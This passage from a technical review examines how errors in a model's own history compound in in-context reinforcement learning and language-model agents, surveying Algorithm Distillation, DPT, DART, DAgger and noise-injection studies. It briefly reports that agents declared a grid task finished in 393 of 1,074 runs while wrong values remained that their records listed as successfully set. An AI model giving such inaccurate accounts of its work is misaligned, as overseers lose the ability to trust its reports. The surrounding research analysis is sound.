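Both effects should lower the empty-context score, so where the scores are equal, neither can be doing much harm. This argument only works if the model needs the history, and in many of these domains it hardly does. On four groups of training tasks, the model was close to the demonstrator's level in its first episode. On the unseen tasks, increasing the supplied history from 500 to 4,000 transitions helped in only three domains: Meta-World, SinerGym and a simulated industrial plant. SinerGym and the industrial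 plant are the most informative, because the history mattered there and the model did as well with its own history as with the supplied one. In Meta-World it did worse with its own, and we can't tell from the scores whether that was because its history was unfamiliar or because it had never seen the task done.

A third condition would help separate the two effects. The model could receive 2,500 transitions from the noisier demonstrators in its training data, chosen to match the reward of the model's own episodes. If it did better with these than with its own transitions, mismatch would be a more likely cause than missing information.

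### Returns over long deployments

Two studies of AD followed returns over longer runs. Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, added a second network that compresses old transitions into a few learned vectors, so the model doesn't have to drop them. The model's input then depends on both its own actions and its own summaries of them. The training histories in Dark Room lasted 1,000 steps, or 50 episodes. Ma and colleagues ran four versions of the compressor beyond that point, and all four improved as experience accumulated, although one fluctuated more than the others. Performance didn't collapse, even though the histories late in these runs were self-generated and longer than any in training.

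Another experiment by Ma and colleagues did produce a decline. A model pulled bandit arms 50 times, then pulled 50 more times on the same task after a delay that filled its history with random, unrewarded actions. All the models had trained with delays of 50 steps. At delays of 100 and 200, an ordinary AD model with a context long enough to hold the whole run did substantially worse, while the model with compressed memory kept up with the source algorithm, UCB.

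Unfamiliar history length is a better explanation for this result than compounding error. The extra steps didn't come from the model's policy, and the ordinary model uses a separate learned vector to mark each position in its input. With a delay of 50, the input never exceeded about 450 positions, so the vectors for later positions had probably received no training.

The second study, *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (Beaussant and Mounsif, 2025), tested AD on four simulated robot tasks. It used Mamba, a type of network that processes a sequence by updating an internal state, and varied the context length. In a task where a two-legged "cheetah" must find the right running speed, only the model whose context held the entire (thinned-out) history learned effectively. Models with shorter contexts levelled off early. Longer contexts also gave the best final results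 in two of the other tasks, but a shorter context made learning more efficient in the simplest one.

Longer contexts keep old mistakes for longer, but in most of these tasks the extra information evidently mattered more, so old mistakes were probably not the main problem. This is only the net effect, and they could still have done some harm. Beaussant and Mounsif found that AD's returns fell short of its source algorithms' final level in every task but the simplest. They didn't run the model on the source's histories, so the shortfall could come from drift or from AD copying the source algorithms poorly.

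They also point out that some source algorithms are unstable, with sudden drops in performance during training, and that AD may copy these drops. A drop in an AD model's returns could therefore be accurate imitation.

### Distance between student and expert histories

A second body of evidence comes from language-model agents, which work on a task by issuing commands and take as input the full record of their earlier commands, reasoning and results. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far these records drift from an expert's. The expert was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the students were two smaller models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained on its runs. The researchers collected 50 rollouts per model on ten randomly chosen software problems.

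The measurement had four steps:

1. A separate language model turned the history at each turn into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that similar histories got similar lists.
2. For each turn, the researchers drew groups of ten such lists from the student's runs and from the expert's.
3. They fitted a normal distribution to each group, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$.
4. They computed the Fréchet distance between each student group and each expert group and took the average.

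For two normal distributions, the usual squared form of this distance is

$$d^2=\lVert\mu_S-\mu_E\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_S+\Sigma_E-2\,(\Sigma_S\Sigma_E)^{1/2}\Big).$$

The first term measures how far apart the average histories are, and the second measures how much the spread around those averages differs. For both students, the distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising more slowly. Ten points are far too few to estimate a distribution in 4,096 dimensions accurately, so some distance would appear even between groups from the same model. Lauffer and colleagues checked this by comparing groups of expert runs with each other, and that distance stayed very low.

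This is direct evidence that history mismatch grows with the length of a run, but not that the student makes more errors per turn. The distance can rise at every turn while the rate of new departures stays the same, as in the recursion for dialogue. Some of the distance may also reflect harmless differences in style. Finished runs presumably drop out, so the later turns compare only long runs, many of which may have gone badly.

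### Switching from student to expert

Lauffer and colleagues also tested whether the mismatch matters by changing the training data. They let the student start on a problem and switched to the expert at a random turn between 0 and 30. The expert then finished the task from the student's history, which was reformatted in the expert's own style and gave no hint that another model had written it. In one example, the student spent 29 turns failing to find a bug, and the expert then found and fixed it.

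They kept only runs whose final code passed the tests and removed runs with long stretches of repeated commands. They then trained the student to predict only the expert's turns, with the student's own turns included in the input. The table gives results for the larger student on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

| Further training of the 32-billion-parameter student | Issues resolved |
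|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert runs | 36.0% |
| 961 switched runs and 961 expert runs | 39.0% |
| 961 switched runs and 2,000 expert runs | 40.0% |
| Switched runs, with the student's turns also as targets | 31.8% |
| Switched runs, without removing repetitive ones | 36.4% |

Training on a mixture of 1,922 runs worked better than training on 3,000 expert runs, so the benefit didn't come from having more data. This supports the claim that histories begun by the student can fill a gap left by expert histories alone. But switched runs also often start with a failure, so the student learns from them how to recover. It might learn the same thing from runs in which an expert makes mistakes on purpose.

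Two details fit the drift explanation less well. If the distance between histories matters, late switches should help most, because the student's history has drifted further by then. With equal amounts of data, switches in turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 led to scores of 31.0, 32.4 and 32.6 per cent. Later switches did score higher, but the largest difference is only eight issues out of 500. Lauffer and colleagues also had GPT-5 sort the failed runs by cause. Loops that never produced an answer made up about 9 per cent of failures after training on 3,000 expert runs and about 10 per cent after training on the best mixture. Loops are the most obvious way for a history to reinforce its own errors, yet training on switched runs didn't reduce their share of failures any further than training on expert runs did.

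### Loops and repeated failures

*DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop as repeating an earlier action and getting the same observation. Across six models from the Qwen3 and Gemini families, 59.5 per cent of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4 per cent of runs without one. Part of this difference would exist even if loops did no harm, because an agent that can't solve a problem is more likely to loop.

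Experiments on retries give more direct evidence of what causes drift, but their results conflict. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small agents tend to repeat a call they have just watched fail. It also cites work by Yang in which retries failed more often when the failed attempt was still in the context than when the context was clean. But *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Gumaan in which small models repeated a failed call most often after the researchers had deleted it. Both results make sense, because a recorded failure is both an example to copy and a warning. Without the record, the model faces the same input that led to the failure.

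How often agents recover from their mistakes also depends on the kind of task and the feedback its environment gives. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software agents often fail to notice their mistakes but recover anyway, because error messages and tests expose them. Agents that operate a computer through its screen notice their mistakes more often but get less useful feedback and stay stuck.

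### Errors planted in the history

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, by Sinha, Arun and colleagues, comes closest to the clean test described above. A model receives a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number. On each turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. The dictionary contains all the information the task requires, and every turn is equally hard. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an old error doesn't automatically count again.

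In ordinary runs, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. A model with constant 99 per cent accuracy would have an even chance of getting through 68 turns without a mistake. The best model tested, Qwen3-32B, fell below even odds within 15 turns, and accuracy on individual turns declined as the runs went on.

To find out why accuracy declines over many turns, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that were wrong, while keeping the model, task and turn the same. If accuracy declines by turn 100 even when the history is fully correct, the length of the input must be the cause, and any further decline when errors are added must come from the errors. The paper reports both effects. The largest models tested, with more than 200 billion parameters, remained nearly perfect at turn 100 when the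 history was correct, but their accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose.

Self-delusion in the strict sense can't explain these errors, because nothing about the task is hidden. The researchers suggest that the model continues the pattern in its context, so a context full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely. Similarly, an AD model predicts more poor actions when its context contains poor recent episodes.

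Prompting ordinary models to write out their working before each answer didn't remove the effect. But Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reinforcement learning may explain this, because it rewards correct answers over likely continuations. Another possible explanation is that they work out each turn afresh, since their reasoning rarely referred to earlier answers.

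The experiment shows that errors in a history can cause more errors. It doesn't measure how much of the decline in an ordinary run they cause, because the planted errors were artificial and their rate was set by hand. To see whether the effect matters in practice, the researchers read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that about 20 per cent of failures in GAIA (questions that require research), 33 per cent in WebShop (online shopping) and 48 per cent in ALFWorld (household tasks) looked like the same effect. These estimates rest on judgements about what caused each failure, not on a controlled comparison.

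### When the world keeps the error

In the addition task, the model changes only its history. Most agents also change something outside their history, such as a file or a database, and correcting the history doesn't undo that change. Pakhomov and colleagues separated the effects of the history from those of the outside changes in newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

The first experiment used a benchmark in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, by looking up the right entries. The researchers froze 319 runs two-thirds of the way through the task, after an agent had entered a wrong value, then let another model continue from that point. The score was the share of the next few entries, usually including the wrong one, that were right at the end. With a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value, the score was 66 per cent, compared with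 51 per cent for an empty note of the same length. When the researchers instead rewrote the record so that the agent seemed to have entered the correct value, the score fell from 50 to 44 per cent. The wrong value was still in the grid, but nothing in the record showed it.

The second experiment used simulated everyday apps. The researchers froze runs after a change to a database and varied whether the change had really happened and whether it was recorded as a success or a failure. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed the whole task.

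| | Record reports failure | Record reports success |
|---|---|---|
| Database unchanged | 45% | 28% |
| Database changed | 38% | 49% |

In both rows, the models did better when the record was true. In six of eight models from four companies, the effect of the record clearly depended on the state of the database.

These results limit what one can conclude from planted errors. An error in the history can mislead a model, as the addition task shows, but it can also reveal what needs fixing. For an in-context learner, a wasted pull in a bandit task is a mistake that also provides information. A test that replaced the learner's actions with better ones would have to replace the rewards too, which would change the learner's evidence about the task.

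False records also arise when researchers don't insert them. In 393 of the 1,074 runs where an agent declared the grid finished, the grid still contained a wrong value that the agent's record listed as successfully set. However, the models in the grid experiment always continued another model's run, so the experiment shows how models respond to a mistaken history but not whether they respond differently to one they generated themselves.

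### What each design can attribute to self-generated history

| Comparison | What it can establish | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied and self-collected bandit histories (Chen and colleagues) | Trained models aren't exact posterior samplers on either | Unnatural test histories, general errors in fitting |
| Empty context and expert context (Polubarov and colleagues) | An upper limit on the harm, where the history matters | Missing information about the task |
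| Returns over a long run (Ma and colleagues; Beaussant and Mounsif) | Whether learning outweighs any harm | Input length, an unstable source, a poor copy |
| Distance between histories (Lauffer and colleagues) | Mismatch exists and grows | Differences in style, a constant rate of departure |
| Training on switched runs (Lauffer and colleagues) | Histories begun by the student add something useful | Examples of recovery, whoever made the mistake |
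| Planted errors (*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*) | Errors in the history cause further errors | Real errors may differ in kind and number |
| Edited record over a fixed world (Pakhomov and colleagues) | The effect of an error depends on whether the record is true | Another model wrote the history |

The evidence that errors in a history cause more errors comes from language models, and the Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering didn't show the effect. For AD and DPT, the long runs make a general collapse unlikely in the tasks tested, but gains from learning could still hide a moderate rise in the error rate. Measuring $G_t$ would reveal such a rise, and this would be easiest in a bandit. One could train an AD model on histories from UCB, have UCB and the model each make the first 50, 100 and 200 pulls on the same tasks, and count how often the model's next pull after each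 history differs from the one UCB would make.

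## Whether noise and broader training data can prevent the drift

The drift would do less harm if the training histories already contained the mistakes that a model makes in use. Before training, researchers commonly add noise to the data or broaden it by hiding parts of each history, softening the targets, disturbing the actions during data collection, or mixing histories from several sources. Only the last two methods add new behaviour to the histories. The methods also differ in whether the action the model learns to predict is still the right one.

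| Change | Effect on the training histories | Is the target still correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | Gaps, but no new actions | Yes, though the model has less information to predict it from |
| Label smoothing | None | Not quite, because every action gets some probability |
| Disturbed actions, intended action as target | Mistakes with their real consequences | Yes, if the demonstrator can respond to the disturbed history |
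| Disturbed actions, executed action as target | The same | Only partly, because the model also learns the noise |
| Mixed sources | More kinds of behaviour | In DPT, yes, if no source knows more than its history shows. In AD, the target becomes a mixture too |

### Hiding input and softening targets

Laskin and colleagues trained the original AD models with masking in every grid task and in Watermaze, hiding a random share of the input tokens (individual observations, actions and rewards). In Dark Key-to-Door, masking 30 to 50 per cent of tokens worked best. The team used 30 per cent for most tasks and 50 per cent for the harder Dark Room.

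The stated reason for masking was to avoid overfitting. Masking might also protect against errors in self-generated histories, since a model that can't rely on any single token may react less to one odd action. The experiment doesn't test this interpretation. All the scores come from models running on their own histories, so it's unclear whether masking helped with those histories in particular or made the model better at predicting actions in general.

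There is also reason to doubt that masking prevents the drift. Masking hides parts of the history but doesn't add mistakes like those in a self-generated one, because every action still visible is one that the source took. It also creates a small mismatch between training and use. Two episodes of Dark Room contain 120 tokens, and the chance that 30 per cent masking leaves all of them visible is less than one in $10^{18}$, so the model effectively never sees a complete history until after training. Masking might weaken latching by hiding some of the repeated actions, but hiding all of them would not work in a bandit, where a reward means little without the arm that produced it.

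Label smoothing changes the training target but leaves the history unchanged. Normally the target gives the recorded action a probability of 1. With smoothing of strength $s$ and $K$ possible actions, the recorded action gets $1-s+s/K$ and each of the others gets $s/K$. Laskin and colleagues used $s=0.2$ in the harder Dark Room, which has five actions, so the recorded action gets 0.84 and the others 0.04 each. They compared three smoothing strengths against no smoothing and found that smoothing improved learning up to a point. They used no smoothing in the other tasks.

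AD samples its actions from the predicted probabilities. If the source always made the same move in a given situation, a model that fitted the smoothed targets exactly would make a different move on 16 per cent of steps, and only about 3 per cent of its 20-step episodes would match the source throughout. Smoothing therefore makes self-generated histories less like the training histories. Scores still went up, probably because smoothing increased exploration. The harder Dark Room has 289 squares and gives a single reward, so a model that puts too much probability on one move may never find the goal.

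### Noise while the expert acts

To show a learner how to recover from mistakes, the data must contain mistakes followed by good actions. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) produces such data by disturbing the expert's controls during the demonstration. The expert aims for one action, the robot carries out a slightly different one, and the expert then corrects the result. The training targets are the actions the expert intended, so the learner learns the corrections but not the disturbances.

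The noise should resemble the learner's own errors. This is circular, because the learner's errors depend on the data and the data depend on the noise. DART deals with this in rounds:

1. Collect demonstrations with an initial level of noise, and train a learner on them.
2. Compare the learner's actions with the expert's on demonstrations, and fit the noise to the differences. For continuous controls, this gives a normal distribution with the covariance of the errors. For discrete actions, it gives the share of steps on which the two disagree.
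3. Scale the noise up or down to match a guess at the final learner's total error.
4. Collect more demonstrations with the new noise, and retrain on everything so far.

In four simulated walking and running tasks, DART did as well as DAgger, which asks the expert to label the learner's own runs. Behaviour cloning did worse in two of the four. DART and DAgger differed most in reward lost during data collection on a simulated humanoid, where noise lowered the expert's reward by only 5 per cent, while the policies that DAgger had to run earned over 80 per cent less than the expert. In another test, four people taught a real robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a cluttered cupboard. After 40 demonstrations per method, the robot succeeded 79 per cent of the time with DART and 49 per cent with behaviour cloning. With twice as much noise, DART's success rate was 72 per cent, perhaps because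 the noise also made the demonstrators' job harder.

The strength of the noise mattered more than its exact shape. Untuned noise of equal strength in every direction did poorly. Noise with a random shape could match DART if its strength was right, but much weaker or stronger noise led to far higher losses. Laskey and colleagues point out that noise doesn't help when the learner can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data, because there are then no errors to prepare for.

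Robots need this more than grid-world agents do because their actions are continuous, so a small error can grow at every step through the physics of the task. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that for simple, smooth learners the error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the expert and the system are both stable. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial. The paper also proves that plain behaviour cloning avoids the problem if the expert's data are spread out enough, but that no method can avoid it from recordings alone when the system is unstable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that adding noise while the expert acts can produce suitable data. In gentler systems, the learner only needs to commit to several actions at a time, with no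 change to the data.

These results concern an expert whose action depends only on the current state. The expert in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) was a script that moved through stages, so its next action also depended on its stage. Past motion normally helps a learner work out the stage, but injected noise adds disturbances to that motion, which can hide what the expert was trying to do. Leaving out the past doesn't solve this, because similar positions can call for different actions at different stages. The paper therefore doesn't treat its noise experiment as a clean test of whether noise reduces the need to commit to many actions at a time.

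An AD model could have the same difficulty, because it uses recent episodes to judge how far the source has progressed, and noise makes a skilled source look like a beginner. But if the targets are the actions the source intended, the model also learns that good actions can follow a run of poor ones, a pattern it needs after its own mistakes. Experiments would have to measure whether the gain exceeds the loss, and a bandit is again the easiest setting. One could replace some of UCB's pulls with random ones while collecting the histories, so that each reward still comes from the recorded arm, and keep UCB's own choices as the targets. One could then check whether the trained model stays closer to UCB on its own histories than a model trained without the noise.

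### Noise as a substitute for learning

*Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2024) uses noise for a different purpose, to replace the training histories that AD needs. Those histories come from many separately trained agents and take a lot of compute to produce. The paper's method, AD$^\varepsilon$, generates synthetic learning histories from a single policy by starting with entirely random actions and gradually removing the randomness.

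Write $\eta$ for the noise level, to keep it apart from the per-step error $\varepsilon$. For each training goal, the procedure is as follows:

1. Start with $\eta=1$.
2. At each step, take a random action with probability $\eta$ and otherwise the policy's action.
3. Save the observation, the action actually taken and the reward.
4. Lower $\eta$ slightly after every action, so that the last tenth of the data contains no noise.
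5. Train a transformer on the result exactly as in AD.

In Dark Room and Key-to-Door, the policy was an oracle that knew the goal's location. The trained models found goals that were not in their training data and performed about as well as ordinary AD. Starting at $\eta=0.5$ made no difference.

Zisman and colleagues also kept the noise from falling to zero, so that the data contained no good policy. The models still did much better than the best behaviour they had trained on.

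| Task | Best policy in the data | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Key-to-Door | 1.00 | 1.74 |
| Watermaze | 0.52 | 0.92 |

A model that copied its training data exactly would perform no better than the data. One possible reason models do better is that their most probable action is better than a typical action in the training histories. When half of all moves are chosen at random from five actions, the oracle's move has a probability of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1. A model that favours the most probable move therefore removes much of the noise. This only works if good moves are common enough to learn from. In Key-to-Door, models still improved on a source that achieved 30 per cent of the best possible score, but not on one that achieved 15 per cent and hardly ever reached the door.

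The speed of the schedule also mattered. Spreading the noise over 2,000 episodes per goal worked better than 200, 4,000 or 10,000. Zisman and colleagues suggest that a fast schedule contains too little exploration and that a slow one makes the improvement hard to detect. The second explanation is doubtful. On the best schedule, $\eta$ fell by 0.000007 per action, so it changed by about a tenth of a percentage point over the 160 transitions in the model's context, too little for any model to detect. The models more likely learned to infer the goal from the rewards and moves in their context, much as DPT models do.

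As a remedy for drift, the curriculum has something to offer, because its histories contain stray actions at every rate from all to none, followed by attempts to reach the goal. It also has two drawbacks. The targets include the random actions, so on average the model learns to predict

$$(1-\eta)\,\pi(a\mid h)+\frac{\eta}{K},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy without noise. This is the same target that label smoothing of strength $\eta$ would give. The other drawback is the risk of self-delusion, because the oracle knows the goal. Its moves become stronger clues as the noise falls, though Dark Room's noise-free rewards would hide most of the damage.

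### Mixing several sources

DPT suits mixed data better than AD because its training target doesn't depend on which algorithm produced the history. An AD model that perfectly imitated a dataset of half UCB and half random play would play at random in half of its runs.

Lin and colleagues trained models on 100,000 bandit histories of 200 pulls each. Thompson sampling produced 0, 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the histories, and uniform random play produced the rest. In theory, with 10 per cent Thompson sampling, the distribution ratio is at most 10, and the bound on lost reward is only about three times as high as with Thompson sampling alone. Yet even the model trained only on uniform play kept up with Thompson sampling for roughly the first 30 pulls.

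This result seems impossible given the number of possible histories. With five arms and rewards of 0 or 1, each pull has ten possible results, so there are $10^t$ histories of length $t$. A dataset of 100,000 histories could contain all of them only up to length 5. At length 30, it could contain at most one in $10^{25}$ of the possible histories.

But the order of the pulls doesn't matter in this bandit. The best prediction depends only on how often each arm has won and lost. The number of possible tallies after $t$ pulls is

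$$\binom{t+9}{9},$$

which is about 212 million for $t=30$, compared with $10^{30}$ histories. It grows roughly as the ninth power of $t$, not exponentially. A model that learns to keep such a tally needs far less coverage than the number of histories suggests, and neighbouring tallies call for similar predictions.

The tallies also suggest why uniform play stops being enough. Suppose the learner has used half its pulls on one arm. After 30 pulls, a particular arm has at least 15 of them in about one of every 4,300 uniform-play histories, so the training data should contain about 23 examples for each arm. After 200 pulls, the chance of at least 100 on a particular arm is about $3\times10^{-21}$, so the data will contain no examples and the model has to extrapolate. This calculation fits the timing of the later losses, but it doesn't prove that missing tallies caused them.

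In tasks with more to remember, there may be no such short summary. An agent in a maze has to keep track of where it has searched, and a software agent's history can contain any text. The number of situations that differ in ways that matter may then grow exponentially.

Lin and colleagues recommend adding histories from an expert algorithm, or from a good algorithm that resembles it. For DPT, this is safe with Thompson sampling, which uses only the information in its history, but risky with an expert that is told which arm is best. If just 1 per cent of the histories came from such an expert and the rest from uniform play, 86 per cent of the histories that begin with five pulls of one particular arm would be the expert's. If a model then happened to pull one arm five times, those pulls would be strong but false evidence that the arm was best, even before counting any rewards. Broader data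 can therefore both reduce covariate shift and cause self-delusion.

### Why random noise misses a model's own errors

Random noise spreads mistakes over all situations and all wrong actions, while a trained model tends to make the same mistake in the same situation. Suppose a model makes the same wrong move ten times in a row. If training noise replaces a tenth of the actions with a random choice from five, it produces a given wrong move with probability 0.02, and ten of them in a row with probability $0.02^{10}$, or about $10^{-17}$. More noise would make such runs less rare, but it would also fill the data with histories that no trained model would produce.

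A bound that Laskey and colleagues use to justify DART shows how much this matters. Let $D$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the noisy expert's runs from the learner's. If the loss at each step is at most 1, the learner's total loss on its own runs differs from its loss on the noisy expert's runs by at most

$$T\sqrt{D/2}.$$

Without noise, $D$ is infinite as soon as the learner does anything that a deterministic expert would never do. Adding noise to the expert's actions makes $D$ finite, but matching the learner's error rate is not enough to keep it small. Suppose there are five actions and a horizon of 100 steps, and the learner and the noisy expert each take a wrong action on 1 per cent of steps. If the learner's errors are random and spread evenly over the wrong actions, its runs have the same distribution as the noisy expert's, and $D=0$. If the learner instead makes the same error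 every time it reaches the same situation, $D$ is about 7 and the bound is 187, although the loss can't exceed 100.

Language models show the same weakness. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, put artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to notice and correct them. They excluded the errors from the training targets so that the models would not learn to make them. The method, borrowed from robotics, brought no significant improvement, even on simple artificial tasks. Models often noticed an error of their own and then repeated it. The training helped much less with the models' own errors than with artificial ones, even when the artificial errors covered the real ones well. This suggests that good coverage is not enough, since how often each kind of error appears in training also affects what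 a model learns.

A newer approach in robotics tries to avoid hand-designed noise. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) describes learning the joint distribution of observations and actions in the demonstrations, then generating new pairs from it, so each new action should suit its observation. But these pairs still come from the expert's data, so they may not resemble the learner's mistakes.

### Inserted mistakes compared with real ones

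*Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of artificial and real mistakes, using document search. A small model takes a question that needs two to four passages of evidence, along with the passages found so far, and picks the next passage. In ordinary training the earlier passages are always correct, but in use the model can pick a wrong one, which then stays in the input for the rest of the search. On questions that need four passages, among searches with evidence still to find, 70 per cent of the model's histories contained a wrong passage by the third step.

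This task suits the comparison because the right next passage is always known. It is the first one on the list of correct passages that the model hasn't picked yet. Wrong picks make the history worse but don't change which passage should come next.

Qiu and colleagues measured the harm by deleting the wrong passages from 1,358 histories. The ordinary model then found a missing correct passage 32.1 per cent of the time, up from 20.8 per cent. The question and the correct passages found so far stayed the same, so the wrong passages must have caused the 11.3-point difference. The model still did far worse than the 67 per cent it reached on histories that had been clean from the start, so most of the gap between 20.8 and 67 per cent came from harder searches.

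Qiu and colleagues then trained several versions of the model. In every version, half the training histories contained only correct passages, while the other half differed between versions. To create artificial mistakes, they took wrong passages from the 100 that the untrained model ranked highest and inserted them at random positions. They matched the numbers of wrong and correct passages to those in real searches. The score is the share of 1,000 test questions for which the first five results contained all the evidence.

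| Other half of the training histories | New selection each epoch | Complete evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct passages only | – | 44.6% |
| Inserted mistakes | No | 47.9% |
| Inserted mistakes | Yes | 47.1% |
| Real searches by the ordinary model | No | 48.4% |
| Real searches by the ordinary model | Yes | 47.0% |
| Real searches by the model in training | Yes | 50.5% |

The largest gain came from histories that changed along with the model. Inserted mistakes brought a little over half of that gain, about as much as real mistakes from a fixed model. The better versions of the two methods were only five questions apart.

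The remaining advantage of 2.6 points is uncertain because each version in the table comes from a single training run. Over five other runs, the best method averaged 49.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its run in the table was therefore unusually good, and its usual lead over inserted mistakes may be closer to one and a half points. Qiu and colleagues also matched the number of inserted mistakes to the number in real searches, so even the inserted mistakes relied on some information from the model's own behaviour.

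The tests on fixed histories show recovery more clearly. After one wrong passage, the ordinary model found a missing correct passage 25.0 per cent of the time. Training on real searches by the ordinary model raised this to 32.2 per cent, and training on searches by the changing model to 35.8 per cent. On clean histories, all three models scored within two percentage points of each other. Deleting the wrong passages now changed the best model's score by only 2.2 points.

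Mistakes would be harder to insert correctly into an in-context learner's history than into a search history. A search history contains no rewards, so a wrong passage can be added without working out what would have happened next. In a bandit or a maze, every inserted action needs a new result from the task, and any of the source's later actions may change in response.

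## Whether training must include histories the learner made itself

When a model's training histories contain its own actions, nobody has to invent plausible mistakes or work out what would have followed them, because the model makes its usual mistakes and the task supplies the real results. The difficulty is getting the right actions to use as training targets. The source never encountered these histories, so the record doesn't contain the right actions for them, and the targets have to come from somewhere else.

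### Asking the expert about the learner's own histories

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's answer. It needs an expert who can say what to do in any situation. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, describe the method as a loop:

1. Run a mixture of expert and learner, in which the expert takes each action with probability $\beta$ and the learner takes the rest.
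2. Ask the expert for the right action at every point in the resulting histories, including the points where the learner acted.
3. Add these pairs of history and action to the data from all earlier rounds.
4. Train the next learner on everything so far, lower $\beta$, and go back to step 1.

As $\beta$ falls towards zero, the new histories become entirely the learner's own.

The guarantee rests on a comparison with hindsight. Let $\ell_i(\pi)$ be the per-step error of a model $\pi$ on the histories that the learner of round $i$ generates. A training method has *no regret* if, over $N$ rounds, the learners do almost as well on average as the best single model chosen afterwards:

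$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i)\;\le\;\underbrace{\min_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi)}_{\varepsilon}\;+\;\gamma_N,\qquad \gamma_N\to 0.$$

At least one learner does no worse than the average, so its error on its own histories is at most $\varepsilon+\gamma_N$. If $u$ is again the most that one wrong action can add to the cost, that learner's total extra cost over $T$ steps is at most $uT(\varepsilon+\gamma_N)$, which is linear in $T$ as long as mistakes are recoverable. With 100 steps, an error of 0.01 and a cost of 2 per mistake, this bound is 2, whereas the quadratic bound for equal errors is 50.5.

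Here $\varepsilon$ measures how well one model can imitate the expert on all the histories that the successive learners produced, including the clumsy early ones, so it may be much larger than the $\varepsilon$ of behaviour cloning. The no-regret condition is proved for suitable convex losses, but it has to be assumed for a transformer.

### Keeping the old answer

Scheduled sampling, proposed by Samy Bengio and colleagues in 2015, was designed to give models that generate sequences the benefit of training on their own histories without an expert. During training on a recorded sequence, the procedure sometimes replaces the true previous item in the input with one the model has just sampled, and does so more often as training goes on. The target remains the next item in the record.

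Ferenc Huszár objected in the same year that this target can be wrong once the input has changed. A record of two symbols shows why. Suppose half of all records are 00 and half are 11, so a good model picks the first symbol at random and then copies it. With probability $q$, training replaces the first symbol with the model's own random pick, which matches the recorded second symbol only half the time. The model that fits this data best copies the first symbol with probability

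$$(1-q)+\frac{q}{2}\;=\;1-\frac{q}{2}.$$

At $q=0.5$ the model copies the first symbol three times in four. At $q=1$ it ignores the first symbol and writes 01 and 10, which never occur in the data, as often as 00 and 11. More data and a larger network don't help, because this model is the true optimum of the training objective.

The same move would be harmless in a bandit where the target is the best arm, because which arm is best doesn't depend on which arms the learner has pulled. But the task has to generate a new reward for every new action, because pairing the learner's pull with the reward from someone else's pull would create false evidence.

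### Mixing the model's own histories into DPT training

In DPT-style training, the simulator knows the best action, so it can label self-generated histories with no extra work. A model $g$ trained on histories from a fixed policy $f$ can have a different loss at deployment, where it acts on its own histories. Wang and colleagues narrow this gap by also training on histories generated by the current model, as an approximation of those the final model will generate.

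Training takes 130 rounds. For the first 50, all histories come from a pool of a million that $f$ generated in advance. In each of the remaining 80, the current model generates 640 histories on newly drawn tasks, or about 51,000 in all. These make up two-thirds of each round's histories, and the rest come from the pool because running the transformer takes longer than running $f$. The target is always the optimal action.

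Let $\kappa$ be the share of fixed histories and $\tilde g$ the version of the model that generated the rest. Proposition 3.2 in the paper bounds the deployment loss by the training error, some statistical terms that shrink with more data, and a mismatch term of order

$$T\,\big[\,\kappa\,W(f,g)+(1-\kappa)\,W(\tilde g,g)\,\big].$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution of histories into the other. As training settles, $\tilde g$ approaches $g$ and the second distance goes to zero. The first remains, but with $\kappa=1/3$ it counts only a third as much as it would with fixed data alone. The paper notes that the constant in front could be very large for a transformer, so the bound explains the design but does not predict its effect. In a test on a 20-armed bandit, results were similar when fixed data made up 10,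 33 or 66 per cent of the training data, and worse only at 90 per cent.

Wang and colleagues compared this schedule with 130 rounds on fixed histories. In every comparison after round 50, the mixture led to lower regret, which is the reward lost relative to always taking the best action. The tasks were setting prices, ordering stock, a linear bandit, and a 20-armed bandit with DPT's own network design. They plot the gain as curves but don't report its size. More training is unlikely to explain the gain, since a mixed round had only 50 batches of data and a round on fixed histories had 1,500.

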